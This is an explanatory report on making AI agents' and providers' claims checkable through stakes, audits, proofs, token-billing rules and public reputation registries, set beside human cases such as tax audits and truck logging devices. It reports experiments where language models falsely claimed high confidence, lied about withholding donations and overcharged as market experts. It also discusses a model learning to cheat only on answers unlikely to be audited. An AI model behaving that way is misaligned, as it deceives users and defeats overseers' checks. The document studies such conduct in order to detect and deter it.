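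Shang and colleagues propose a middle course in which auditors check a provider more often when its replies look unusual. After a failed audit, the share of the stake forfeited rises from 20% to 50%, and the stake stays at risk for 200 rounds after the provider gives notice. In simulations with a basic forfeiture of 20%, a provider that cheated at the most profitable constant rate still gained about 3%. The gain disappeared when the basic forfeiture was 30%. Those simulations audited at least a fifth of all answers, far more than the 1% in the example. The formal guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate above a minimum that the system's designers choose.

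### Why auditors stop checking

The formulas so far assume that the auditor always does its checks. Suppose a check costs the auditor k, a catch earns it a bounty B, and a fraction q of answers are false. A check then earns qB − k on average, which is negative once q falls below k/B. If a re-run costs 1 cent and a catch earns $1, the auditor stops checking when fewer than 1% of answers are false. Providers notice and cheat more, which makes checking profitable again.

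The provider and the auditor can settle at a point where 1% of answers are false and the auditor checks just often enough to make cheating break even. If the bounty stayed at $1, a larger stake would let the auditor check less often but wouldn't reduce cheating. Raising the bounty to $10 would lower the rate of false answers to 0.1%. But if the bounty equals the whole forfeited sum, a provider can have a friend report it, collect the bounty and hand the money back.

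An auditor that could commit to a fixed rate of random checks would avoid the problem. The system could also plant false answers at a rate above k/B, so that checking is always worthwhile. A flat fee for each check doesn't work by itself, because the auditor can take the fee, skip the check and report that it found nothing wrong.

Wang and colleagues make auditors show their work:

1. Each auditor re-runs the model over the finished reply and commits to the intermediate values it gets.
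2. After all the auditors have committed, a random draw selects some positions in those values.
3. The auditors reveal their values at those positions, and a smart contract compares them, allowing for rounding.

An auditor that skipped the re-run has nothing that matches. In the paper's example, auditors who agree with the majority earn 6 units and the others lose 2. (An earlier formula in the paper would penalise any auditor whose values differ from the provider's, which would punish an auditor for catching a cheat.)

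A rejected provider can accept a loss of 2 units or appeal to a larger group. An appeal leaves it with 6 units if it wins and −10 if it loses, so appealing is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above one half. If most auditors are honest, honest providers should expect to win and dishonest ones to lose. However, a thin majority makes appeals expensive because they need more auditors. By the paper's formula, a 99% reliable verdict takes about 60 auditors if 70% are honest, and about 230 if 60% are.

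The proof about appeals assumes that honest auditors always do the work, so it doesn't show that self-interested ones would. Whether they would depends on the revealed values, but a provider could privately send its values to a friendly auditor, who could commit to them without running anything. Selecting auditors at random makes this harder to arrange, but comparing the values can't detect it.

### Checking a few of the checks

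Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, study the same problem in Shelby, a storage network. Providers keep pieces of customers' files and audit one another by asking for a Merkle proof that a piece is still there. An auditor earns a reward for each audit it reports as passed. The paper proves that with these peer audits alone, the only stable outcome in which providers don't randomise is that nobody stores anything, nobody audits, and everybody reports that everyone else passed.

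Shelby's answer is to inspect a small random sample of the "passed" reports. The auditor must produce the proof it received, and a blockchain checks it exactly. Let p be the chance of inspection, R the reward, k the cost of an audit and ε the share of honest providers' proofs that fail by accident. Auditors do the work if the penalty is at least

R(1 − p)/p + k/(εp)

and the reward is high enough to cover the cost of auditing. The first term stops auditors from reporting a pass when they received no valid proof. The second stops them from reporting a pass without looking. It grows as failures become rarer, because an auditor who never looks is wrong only when something has failed.

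Shelby's engineers estimate a reward of $0.0000005, a cost of $0.0000001 and one inspection per 5,000 reports. The first term is then a quarter of a cent. The second is 5 cents if 1% of proofs fail, but $500 if one in a million does. Shelby's planned penalty of about $1,000 is enough if at least one proof in two million fails.

Crystal and colleagues conclude that honesty is comfortably the better strategy, but by the same numbers, honest auditors have little room for error. An auditor that can't produce a proof faces an expected penalty of 20 cents, against a profit of $0.0000004 per audit. It would lose money if it misplaced more than about two proofs in a million. Goren works on Shelby at Aptos Labs, which helped design Shelby.

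The result also assumes that each provider acts as one independent player in a single round. Colluding providers can skip their audits of one another, but if they make up less than half the network, storing their files is still their best strategy. The proposed fix for the skipped audits is to have auditors commit, when they file their reports, to the proofs they received.

Shelby's method depends on a final check that is never wrong. Checking Merkle proofs on a blockchain is exact but costs more than a peer audit, so Shelby does it only occasionally. For language models, re-running an answer can produce false alarms. A full proof of inference avoids them but takes much more computation.

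### What proofs and audits cost per answer

This illustrative calculation assumes a request with a 1,024-token prompt and a one-token reply, a GPU that costs $2.50 an hour, and a processor thread that costs 4 cents an hour. FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, needs about nine seconds of GPU time to prove such a request in a batch, 72 times as much as ordinary serving. Serving the request without a proof therefore costs about 0.009 cents.

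An auditor re-runs one answer in a hundred and records the result on a blockchain for 0.32 cents, as measured by Wang and colleagues. A provider that fails an audit forfeits 20% of its stake. The provider expects to give a million answers over a year and could save its whole running cost by cheating, so the repeated-game formula requires a stake of about $90. Tying up that money costs 5% a year.

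| Cents per answer | Proof with every answer | Random audit of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Making the proof or re-running the model | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Verifying the proof or recording the audit | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Tying up the stake | – | 0.0005 |
| **Total** | **0.67** | **about 0.004** |

Audits are about 180 times cheaper than proving every answer, and most of their cost is the blockchain fee. But the table assumes that audits never accuse an honest provider. At VeriLLM's false alarm rate of 1.9%, an honest provider that kept topping up its stake would fail 190 audits a year and forfeit $18 each time. That adds 0.34 cents per answer, half the cost of proving every answer. Such an audit system needs a more exact second check before anyone loses money.

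Proofs could provide that second check. If the provider served an integer version of the model, an auditor could repeat the computation exactly, and the provider would need a proof only when their results differed. Even 190 proofs a year would cost less than $2.

Simple claims can be proved quickly enough that there is little reason to check only a sample of them. Gopalakrishna's proof that an order is within its limit, for example, takes about 13 milliseconds to make and verify.

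### When a proof is worth the extra cost

Audits deter cheating only if the agent has something to lose. Without a stake or an enforceable contract, a buyer can only withhold the fee. In the example where the fee is 4 cents and cheating saves 1 cent, the buyer would have to audit a quarter of all answers before paying. An agent that exists for one task has no future income to protect, and an anonymous agent can return under another name. A stake can replace reputation in both cases, but only if it stays locked until the audits are finished. A valid proof is equally convincing whether or not the buyer knows the agent that supplied it.

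The harm from a single false answer also matters, because an audit usually comes too late to prevent it. Suppose an answer from the wrong model could cause an irreversible loss of $1,000. To prevent that loss, the planner must verify a proof before it acts, so the provider can't wait to prove a batch of answers together. A separate proof takes 59 seconds of GPU time and costs about 4 cents, so it is worth buying if the chance of such a loss is above about 1 in 24,000. However, the proof guards only against the wrong model or an altered computation.

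Private data is another reason to prefer proofs. An auditor that isn't allowed to see the client's file can't re-run the check on the total, but it can verify a range proof. To catch a false committed total, someone who is allowed to read the file still has to inspect it, so a firm may want proofs for every order and audits of the data behind a few of them.

### Whether penalties change what a model does

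The theory describes someone who compares a gain with an expected loss. A company that secretly swaps in a cheaper model fits this description well because it keeps the saving and owns the stake it could lose. A model that falsely reports that a job is finished does not fit well, since it loses no money and its behavior comes from training. A penalty can affect that behavior only indirectly, if the company trains or supervises the model differently, or if the prompt mentions the penalty and this changes what the model does.

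The right size of the penalty is also different for mistaken reports than for deliberate ones. With a $5 stake, each false report costs the company 1 cent on average, so it has reason to spend up to 1 cent on preventing one. That is enough to deter the company from deliberately filing a false report to save 1 cent. But if a mistaken report costs the client $1,000, the company would take enough care only if its expected penalty were also $1,000. At the same audit rate and forfeiture, that would require a stake of $500,000.

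A provider's stake won't deter an outsider who plants instructions in a client's file, although it may persuade the provider to improve its defences.

The condition cαS ≥ Δ assumes that every answer is equally likely to be audited. A model trained against audits could learn to recognise which answers are likely to be audited and cheat only on the others, where c is effectively zero. Choosing answers to audit at random, after they are final, prevents this as long as no kind of task is exempt.

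Models react to incentives that exist only in words. The Gemini sellers in *Toolflation* exaggerated more when their prompt tied revenue to being selected, although they earned nothing either way. But models may not weigh a 1% chance of a fine correctly. A model might ignore such a small risk or become so cautious that it refuses useful work, and the formula predicts neither response.

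## What AI agents and providers do when their reports can be checked

Most commercial language model providers charge a fixed price per token. Only the provider sees how its model divided a reply into tokens, so the count on the bill is self-reported.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* why charging by the token rewards providers for overstating token counts. Suppose a user asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could instead report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The user would see the same text and notice nothing, but would pay twice as much for the word.

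The provider's profit on a reply is

profit = p × m − k × n − h

Here m is the number of tokens the provider reports, n is the number the model generated, p is the price per token, k is the cost of generating one, and h is the cost of working out a false count. The generation cost depends on n, so each extra token reported adds p to the profit. Splitting words arbitrarily to inflate the count costs almost nothing.

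An arbitrary split of the text into tokens would be easier to expose if the provider had to disclose each token's probability. Many services let the model choose only among the most likely tokens at each step, so it could not have produced some splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard. But they wrote a shortcut that finds longer plausible splits, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running it.

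### Paying by the character

Providers have no incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens if every split costs the same. Otherwise, a provider will report whichever split costs more. If "Damascus" costs more as four tokens than as two, a provider whose model generated two will report four. Any token can be split into single characters, so its price has to equal the total price of its characters. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that no other rule that prices tokens separately removes the incentive. If all characters cost the same, the provider is charging by the character.

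If the provider charges per character, "Damascus" is billed as eight characters however the provider splits it, and the user can check the bill by counting, without a proof, an auditor or a deposit. But the provider's profit then varies from token to token. The token "ascus" earns five times as much as "s", although the two cost about the same to generate. The provider can still choose a price per character that preserves its average profit margin.

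This rule removes only the gain from misreporting how the model split the text. A provider could still earn more by making its model wordier.

### Auditing a token count

A second paper by the same group, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), keeps per-token pricing and adds an auditor. The paper assumes that the auditor is trustworthy and knows the model's probability for every possible next token.

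1. The auditor sends the provider a prompt and receives a reply with its token count.
2. It uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text.
3. It subtracts this estimate from the reported count to get the excess, E.
4. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1 + λE after each reply. The weight λ sets how strongly each reply counts.
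5. It accuses the provider if the score ever passes 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable chance of a false accusation.

With α at 5%, the limit is 20. If λ is 0.1 and the excess is one token in every reply, the score grows by 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 replies. A smaller excess takes longer to detect but also earns the provider less.

An honest provider's excess averages zero, so its score doesn't tend to grow. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can keep checking for as long as it likes without raising the risk of a false accusation above 5%.

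In tests with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit caught cheating providers within about 70 replies. The researchers wrote the cheating strategies themselves, so the tests don't measure how often real providers overcharge. The auditor also needs access that commercial providers rarely give. The paper points to Article 74 of the EU AI Act, which lets authorities demand source code, but only for high-risk systems and only after other checks have proved insufficient.

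In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that dishonest providers can evade existing token audits, including this one. They conclude that a token count has to be tied to evidence the provider doesn't control, such as an enclave's attestation, a proof of inference or a re-run by a third party.

Such evidence matters most when the user can't see the text. Hoque and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models returned only a short summary of their reasoning, while OpenAI billed for all of it. Charging per character doesn't help, because the user can't count hidden characters. An enclave that counted the tokens during generation and signed the total could let the user check the bill without revealing the reasoning.

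### Confidence reports from a paid agent

When a provider pads its bills, a company is misreporting for profit. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests whether a language model also misreports when its report affects its earnings in a game.

A user can do a task herself or pay an agent to do it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It collects its fee even if it fails. Suppose the finished task is worth $10 to the user, doing it herself costs her $6, and the agent charges $2. She should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. She learns how the agent did only if she delegates, and she then revises her opinion of its honesty and ability.

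Arghal and colleagues prove that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game, because the agent could gain by misreporting. A user who expected honesty would attribute any failure after a "high" report to bad luck, so an agent with poor odds of success could report "high" without damaging its reputation.

In the experiment, a language model played the agent, and a formula stood in for a perfectly rational user. The researchers combined 25 sets of user beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability with four levels of patience, meaning how much the agent values future fees. The prompt told the model its true chance of success, so a false report couldn't come from misjudging its own ability.

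The model falsely reported "high" on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and correctly reported "high" on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete. In 75 of the 100 settings, it made false reports on at least half of the hard tasks.

The model lied less often than the theory predicts for a perfectly calculating agent. In settings where such an agent would always report "high", the model did so on 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have underestimated how much the user trusted it. Its average estimate of the chance that she would delegate after a "high" report was 68%, when the true chance was 100%.

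The researchers then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and asked for a confidence score, without telling it the true odds.

| | Asked directly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

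The model was already overconfident before the game, which doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Its scores also became less useful for telling which answers were right. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the false reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent misreported could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

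The experiment varied the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, but not whether the user could verify a report. She always saw the result if she delegated, and only then. Even the result is a weak check on the report, since an agent with a 90% chance of success sometimes fails. To expose exaggeration, an auditor would have to compare many reports with their results, or ask the same model the same questions when nothing depended on the answers.

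### Donors that report their own actions

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose false reports another agent can contradict. In each round of its game, a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it can post a public message about what the donor did. Later donors can read the message before deciding whether to help that donor.

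In one version, the donor also posts its own account of its action, which may be false. Zhu and colleagues ran this version five times with each of eight models and told every agent to maximise its own long-term score.

| Model | Gave, when only recipients posted | Gave, when donors also posted | Donor's account was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning mode) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
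| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat mode) | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |

Models that usually gave had little to lie about. Qwen3-235B never gave in this version and lied about it in 64% of rounds. In one round, its reasoning was that the recipient would report the truth, but other agents wouldn't know which of the two conflicting messages to believe. Giving nothing saved it a point each time it was the donor, but no one in the group received a gift.

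Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still supports cooperation in most models when donors can lie. Their figures also suggest that letting donors post can reduce giving, which fell sharply in three models. The size of that effect is uncertain because each model had only five runs and results differed widely between runs.

The recipient saw the donor's action in every round, so the self-report experiment didn't vary verifiability either. In a closer comparison from the same paper, o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never gave when nobody could post messages, but gave 98% and 100% of the time, respectively, when recipients could. Telling outsiders about an action can therefore change what an agent does, but this comparison didn't measure whether reports were true.

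Not every model responded to the incentive. In theory, reputation can sustain giving only if an agent values a point in the next round at least a fifth as much as a point now, since a gift takes 1 point from the giver and brings 5. When the researchers lowered that value to a tenth, o4-mini gave only 1% of the time, but GPT-4o mini still gave every time. GPT-4o mini may be honest more by default than because it could be exposed.

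### A public ledger of agents and reviews

Since January 2026, agents outside the laboratory have had a public system for sharing reputations. ERC-8004, also called "Trustless Agents", is a standard with three registries for recording information about AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains.

- **Identity.** Each agent gets a permanent number and a link to a file that describes it and lists its services.
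- **Reputation.** Clients post a numerical score, with optional labels such as "uptime". They can also link to a file with evidence of the job or the payment.
- **Validation.** Independent checkers record whether an agent's work passed. They might re-run it with a deposit at stake, verify a zero-knowledge proof, or check an enclave's attestation.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no confirmed Validation Registry, the part of the standard that would hold proofs, on any of the main networks, so agents could rely only on descriptions and reviews.

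| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
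| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, more than half of agents have no link to a description, and the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of agents. Some of that concentration is legitimate, because platforms register agents in bulk and then hand them to users.

Reviewers score agents on different scales, some from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and more than 700 entries on Base record revenue. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme entry can outweigh all the others. The most-reviewed agent has 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Even if scores were capped at 100, one extra perfect score would raise the typical agent's average above 90.

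Reviewers can attach evidence of a real transaction, but almost none do. To check whether reviewers had paid for a service without attaching the receipt, Xiong and colleagues searched Base for any transfer of the kind used by x402, a common payment system for agents. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made one, and they wrote 5.1% of the reviews. Most reviews therefore can't come from customers who paid in that way.

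Manipulating reviews costs less than it could earn. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a review. The contract stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can get around this by using a new wallet.

To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced which account first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged wallets with a common source. A common source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a platform or an exchange might fund many unrelated users from one account. Other patterns also suggest coordination, such as groups of reviewers that moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

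Like a signed log, the blockchain records who posted each review and when. But the reviews are poor evidence because the contract accepts them without proof that the reviewer used the agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each review to cite a payment or task that others can verify. This would make fake reviews more expensive, but an owner could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and get most of the money back. So they also suggest requiring a deposit that false reviewers would lose, and limiting the influence of wallets funded from the same source.

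### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to measure how often language-model agents misreport while randomising the probability of an audit, whether reports are attributed to named agents, or whether proof is required, although several come close.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests how models report the factors behind an answer under two audit rules. The chance of an audit depended on the model's report under the first rule but not under the second. Models chose from a menu of reports, including a truthful one, one that hid every factor and one that exaggerated them all. When the menu showed the expected payoff of each report, models overwhelmingly hid the factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much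 less often.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that audit design can change a model's report. But choosing the option with the highest payoff from a printed table is much easier than weighing a possible audit in the middle of a job. The experiment also compared two ways of choosing what to audit and did not test different amounts of auditing.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) varies what the prompt tells sellers without changing their chance of being penalized. Language models acted as competing merchants, and the researchers compared their claims with the true attributes of each item. False claims remained common under six versions of an honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict order and an ethical appeal. Only a warning that described the loss of reputation reduced them substantially, and of the four models named, it did so only for GPT-4.1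 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still made false claims 48% and 43% of the time. Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%.

Another group of experiments uses markets like car repair, where the expert who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair. The customer may never learn whether an expensive repair was necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes two ways to protect the customer. Under "verifiability", the customer can see which repair the expert made, so the expert has to charge the price of that repair. Under "liability", the expert must fix the problem but can charge for either the cheaper or the more expensive repair.

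*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) compares such rules using language models as both experts and customers. Under liability, every customer agreed to see an expert, but the experts always overcharged unless the researchers had given them a dislike of unequal outcomes. Experts that aimed to maximise everyone's total gains cheated least under verifiability but overcharged under liability.

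These markets vary verifiability, but the verifiable version makes a false bill impossible. That resembles a system that rejects any claim without a valid proof. This version can't show whether agents would bill honestly if a false bill were possible but risky. An expert in it could still carry out an unnecessary repair and bill for it accurately.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the audit rate from 5% to 100% but keeps the agents' reports the same at every rate. It therefore measures how much payments fluctuate when audits are rare, but does not test whether agents would lie more.

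### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment could borrow the file-review tasks from the overclaiming study. Agents would review folders of files and report which ones they had read, and a log outside their control would record the truth. They would earn points for each file they claimed to have read. The researchers would then assign each agent at random to a combination of these conditions:

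| What varies | Possible settings | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probability | 0%, 10%, 30% or 100% of reports | Does more checking reduce false claims? |
| Penalty | The same at every rate, or larger when audits are rarer | Do agents respond to the chance of an audit or to the expected loss? |
| Attribution | A lasting name on each report, or anonymous reports | Does a reputation to protect make agents more honest? |
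| Proof | Free text, or a signed receipt for every file | Do false claims disappear, or move to matters that the receipts don't cover? |

If an agent gains 1 point for a false claim and loses 5 for getting caught, honesty earns more points on average once the auditor checks more than a fifth of reports. Researchers could test audit rates of 10% and 30% to see whether agents' behaviour changes around that point. They would have to compare every report with the log, including those the auditor skipped, because the audited reports alone would give too few cases at low rates. They should also count omissions and refusals, since an agent could avoid a penalty by saying or doing less.

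*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) shows how to study a market by changing one rule at a time. In its simulated job market, agents bid lower and trained less when they could see the previous round's winning prices, and trained more when pay depended on the quality of their work. The study didn't measure misreporting, but its agents worked over many rounds and could learn from earlier results. Agents in an audit experiment need to be able to do the same, because an agent that forgets each penalty can respond only to the description of penalties in its prompt.

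Some groups should read the audit rule in their prompt and others should learn it only from experience. The researchers would need about 400 reports in each group to detect a fall in false claims from 50% to 40% with reasonable confidence, and more if reports on the same folder tend to share errors.

The 100% setting would also help distinguish mistakes from strategic false claims. If agents know the auditor will check every report and still make as many false claims as before, they are probably making mistakes or failing to understand the penalty. Better training or automatic checks would then help more than larger fines.

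## What happened when human self-reports became checkable

Researchers have run similar experiments on people, using tax returns and pollution readings instead of file reviews. Other studies follow a rule change that replaced people's own records with machine records. Together, these studies show how reports change when someone can check them, and whether people also change their behavior or only what they report.

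### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, which can compare them with the tax return. For other income, such as a self-employed person's takings, the authority often has only the taxpayer's own report. Audits found almost no evasion on income reported by others, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. Auditors can miss cash payments, so the real gap may be wider.

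Wage earners and the self-employed differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove on its own that outside reporting keeps people honest. The audit letters are better evidence because recipients were chosen at random. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income but didn't affect income that employers and banks had already reported. An audit the year before had the same pattern of effects. Letters warning that an audit was certain had a larger effect than letters warning of a 50% chance.

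Higher tax rates, which raise the gain from cheating, increased evasion only a little. The results suggest that most Danes declare their income because they couldn't get away with hiding it, not because they are unwilling to cheat. The study measured what people declared, so it doesn't show whether the checks also changed how they earned their money.

An employer's wage report lets a tax authority check what a worker declares, just as a receipt signed by a service lets others check an agent's claim to have called it. Both checks can fail if the two parties collude, as when an employer and a worker agree on cash wages and report nothing.

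### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

An outside report is less useful when the reporter depends on the party it reports on. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement. Factories under the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results.

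The sample was 473 factories. For a random half of them, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

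Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories under the ordinary system. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% exceeded it in the re-checks. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day, which might explain some of the difference. But auditors in the reformed group also arranged their visits in advance, and their readings were much closer to the re-checks.

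Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges to record a reading as within the limit. In the reformed group, the gap was about 5 points. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers hadn't randomised the bonus. They argue that higher pay alone would have achieved little, since auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

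Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the ordinary system about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends on extreme readings from a few factories in the ordinary system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

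The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. Readings more than ten times the limit led to a closure notice or a disconnected power supply over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face either penalty, even if its auditor reported honestly.

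### Automatic air monitors in China

Local governments in China once reported their own air pollution, and the central government rewarded them for meeting its reduction targets. VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) describes how this encouraged them to under-report. The central government then automated the monitoring through a programme that began in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

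Cities switched on different days, so researchers could estimate how far off the earlier figures had been. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch, in 654 comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the air itself did not change at the switch, a true level of 100 had previously been reported as about 74. Some of that gap may have come from poor measurement rather than deliberate under-reporting.

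Air pollution does seem to have stayed the same. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, re-examined the study using aerosol optical depth, which measures how much the particles in the air block sunlight and does not depend on reports from city officials. They found no jump in the full sample, and only a negligible one in part of it when they used alternative weather data.

Greenstone and colleagues found that after the switch, people searched online more for face masks and air filters, and such searches are a good predictor of purchases. Residents had apparently been buying too little protection because the official pollution figures were too low. Similarly, a planner that relies on an agent's inflated success rate may skip checks that it would otherwise have made.

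### Honest logs and faster trucks

US truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, a limit meant to prevent accidents caused by fatigue. They used to record their hours on paper. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device in the cab, which records driving time automatically. These devices are harder to manipulate than paper logs, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

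Drivers kept more truthful logs and stayed within the hours limit more often. According to an analysis in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), the worst violations of the hours rules had fallen by roughly 36% soon after the change, and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly.

The devices didn't bring the safety gains that the Department of Transportation had predicted, which were 1,844 fewer crashes and 26 fewer deaths a year. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested the prediction with data from four million roadside inspections, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Accidents didn't fall among the small carriers and owner-drivers that the rule most affected, and they rose relative to those of large carriers, many of which already had the devices. Balthrop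 told Heavy Duty Trucking that unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, had increased by about a third among carriers that adopted the devices.

Many drivers are paid by the mile, which would explain the change. Suppose a driver has a 660-mile route and normally averages 55 miles an hour. The trip takes 12 hours, but the driver could write down 11 in a paper log. With an accurate log, the driver has to average 60 to finish within the 11-hour limit, or stop short and earn less.

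The evidence that the devices increased crashes is weaker than the evidence that they improved compliance. The government introduced them nationally, not at random, so other changes could have affected small carriers. The university's summary says the rule "may" have contributed to an increase in crashes, while Balthrop thinks it probably did. FreightWaves, a freight news site, reports that fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4% from 2016 to 2020, but a national trend can't isolate the effect of one rule.

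### Effort moves to what nobody measures

Economists had a theory for this sort of result long before the devices existed. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well.

In a simple version, the worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another, and how tiring the job is depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The employer pays

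pay = fixed wage + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂

The worker earns more by moving an hour to whichever task has the higher bonus rate, so works on both only if the two rates, β₁ and β₂, are equal. If nobody can measure the second task, β₂ has to be zero, and any bonus on the first task, however small, draws all the effort away from the second.

Suppose a claims clerk is content to work eight hours for a fixed wage and, if asked, spends four getting through files and four checking them carefully. If the value of the work is the product of the hours spent on each task, it is 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for each file, the clerk might work ten hours but spend them all getting through files, and the value would be 10 × 0 = 0. The model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

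Trucking differs slightly because the logging device didn't add a reward. Drivers already had a reason to cover more miles, and the device blocked one way of doing so but didn't stop them from driving faster. In both cases, though, better measurement of one part of the job made an unmeasured part worse.

The same could happen with an agent that earns credit for every signed receipt showing that it opened a file. Agents in the overclaiming study sometimes opened every file but read less than half of the lines, even without such a reward. Rewarding receipts in training could make this more common, and every receipt would still be genuine.

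In the model, the employer can remedy the neglect of an unmeasured task by measuring it too, reducing the bonus on the measured task, or dividing the tasks between different jobs. Dividing them may be easier with software than with people. One agent could do the work that receipts can verify, and another, given no extra reward for speed or volume, could do the work that needs judgement.

### What could carry over to software agents

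The Danish evidence on third-party reports depends little on what taxpayers are like. A false wage figure can be detected because it doesn't match the employer's, and an agent's false token count can be detected in the same way by comparing it with an independent meter.

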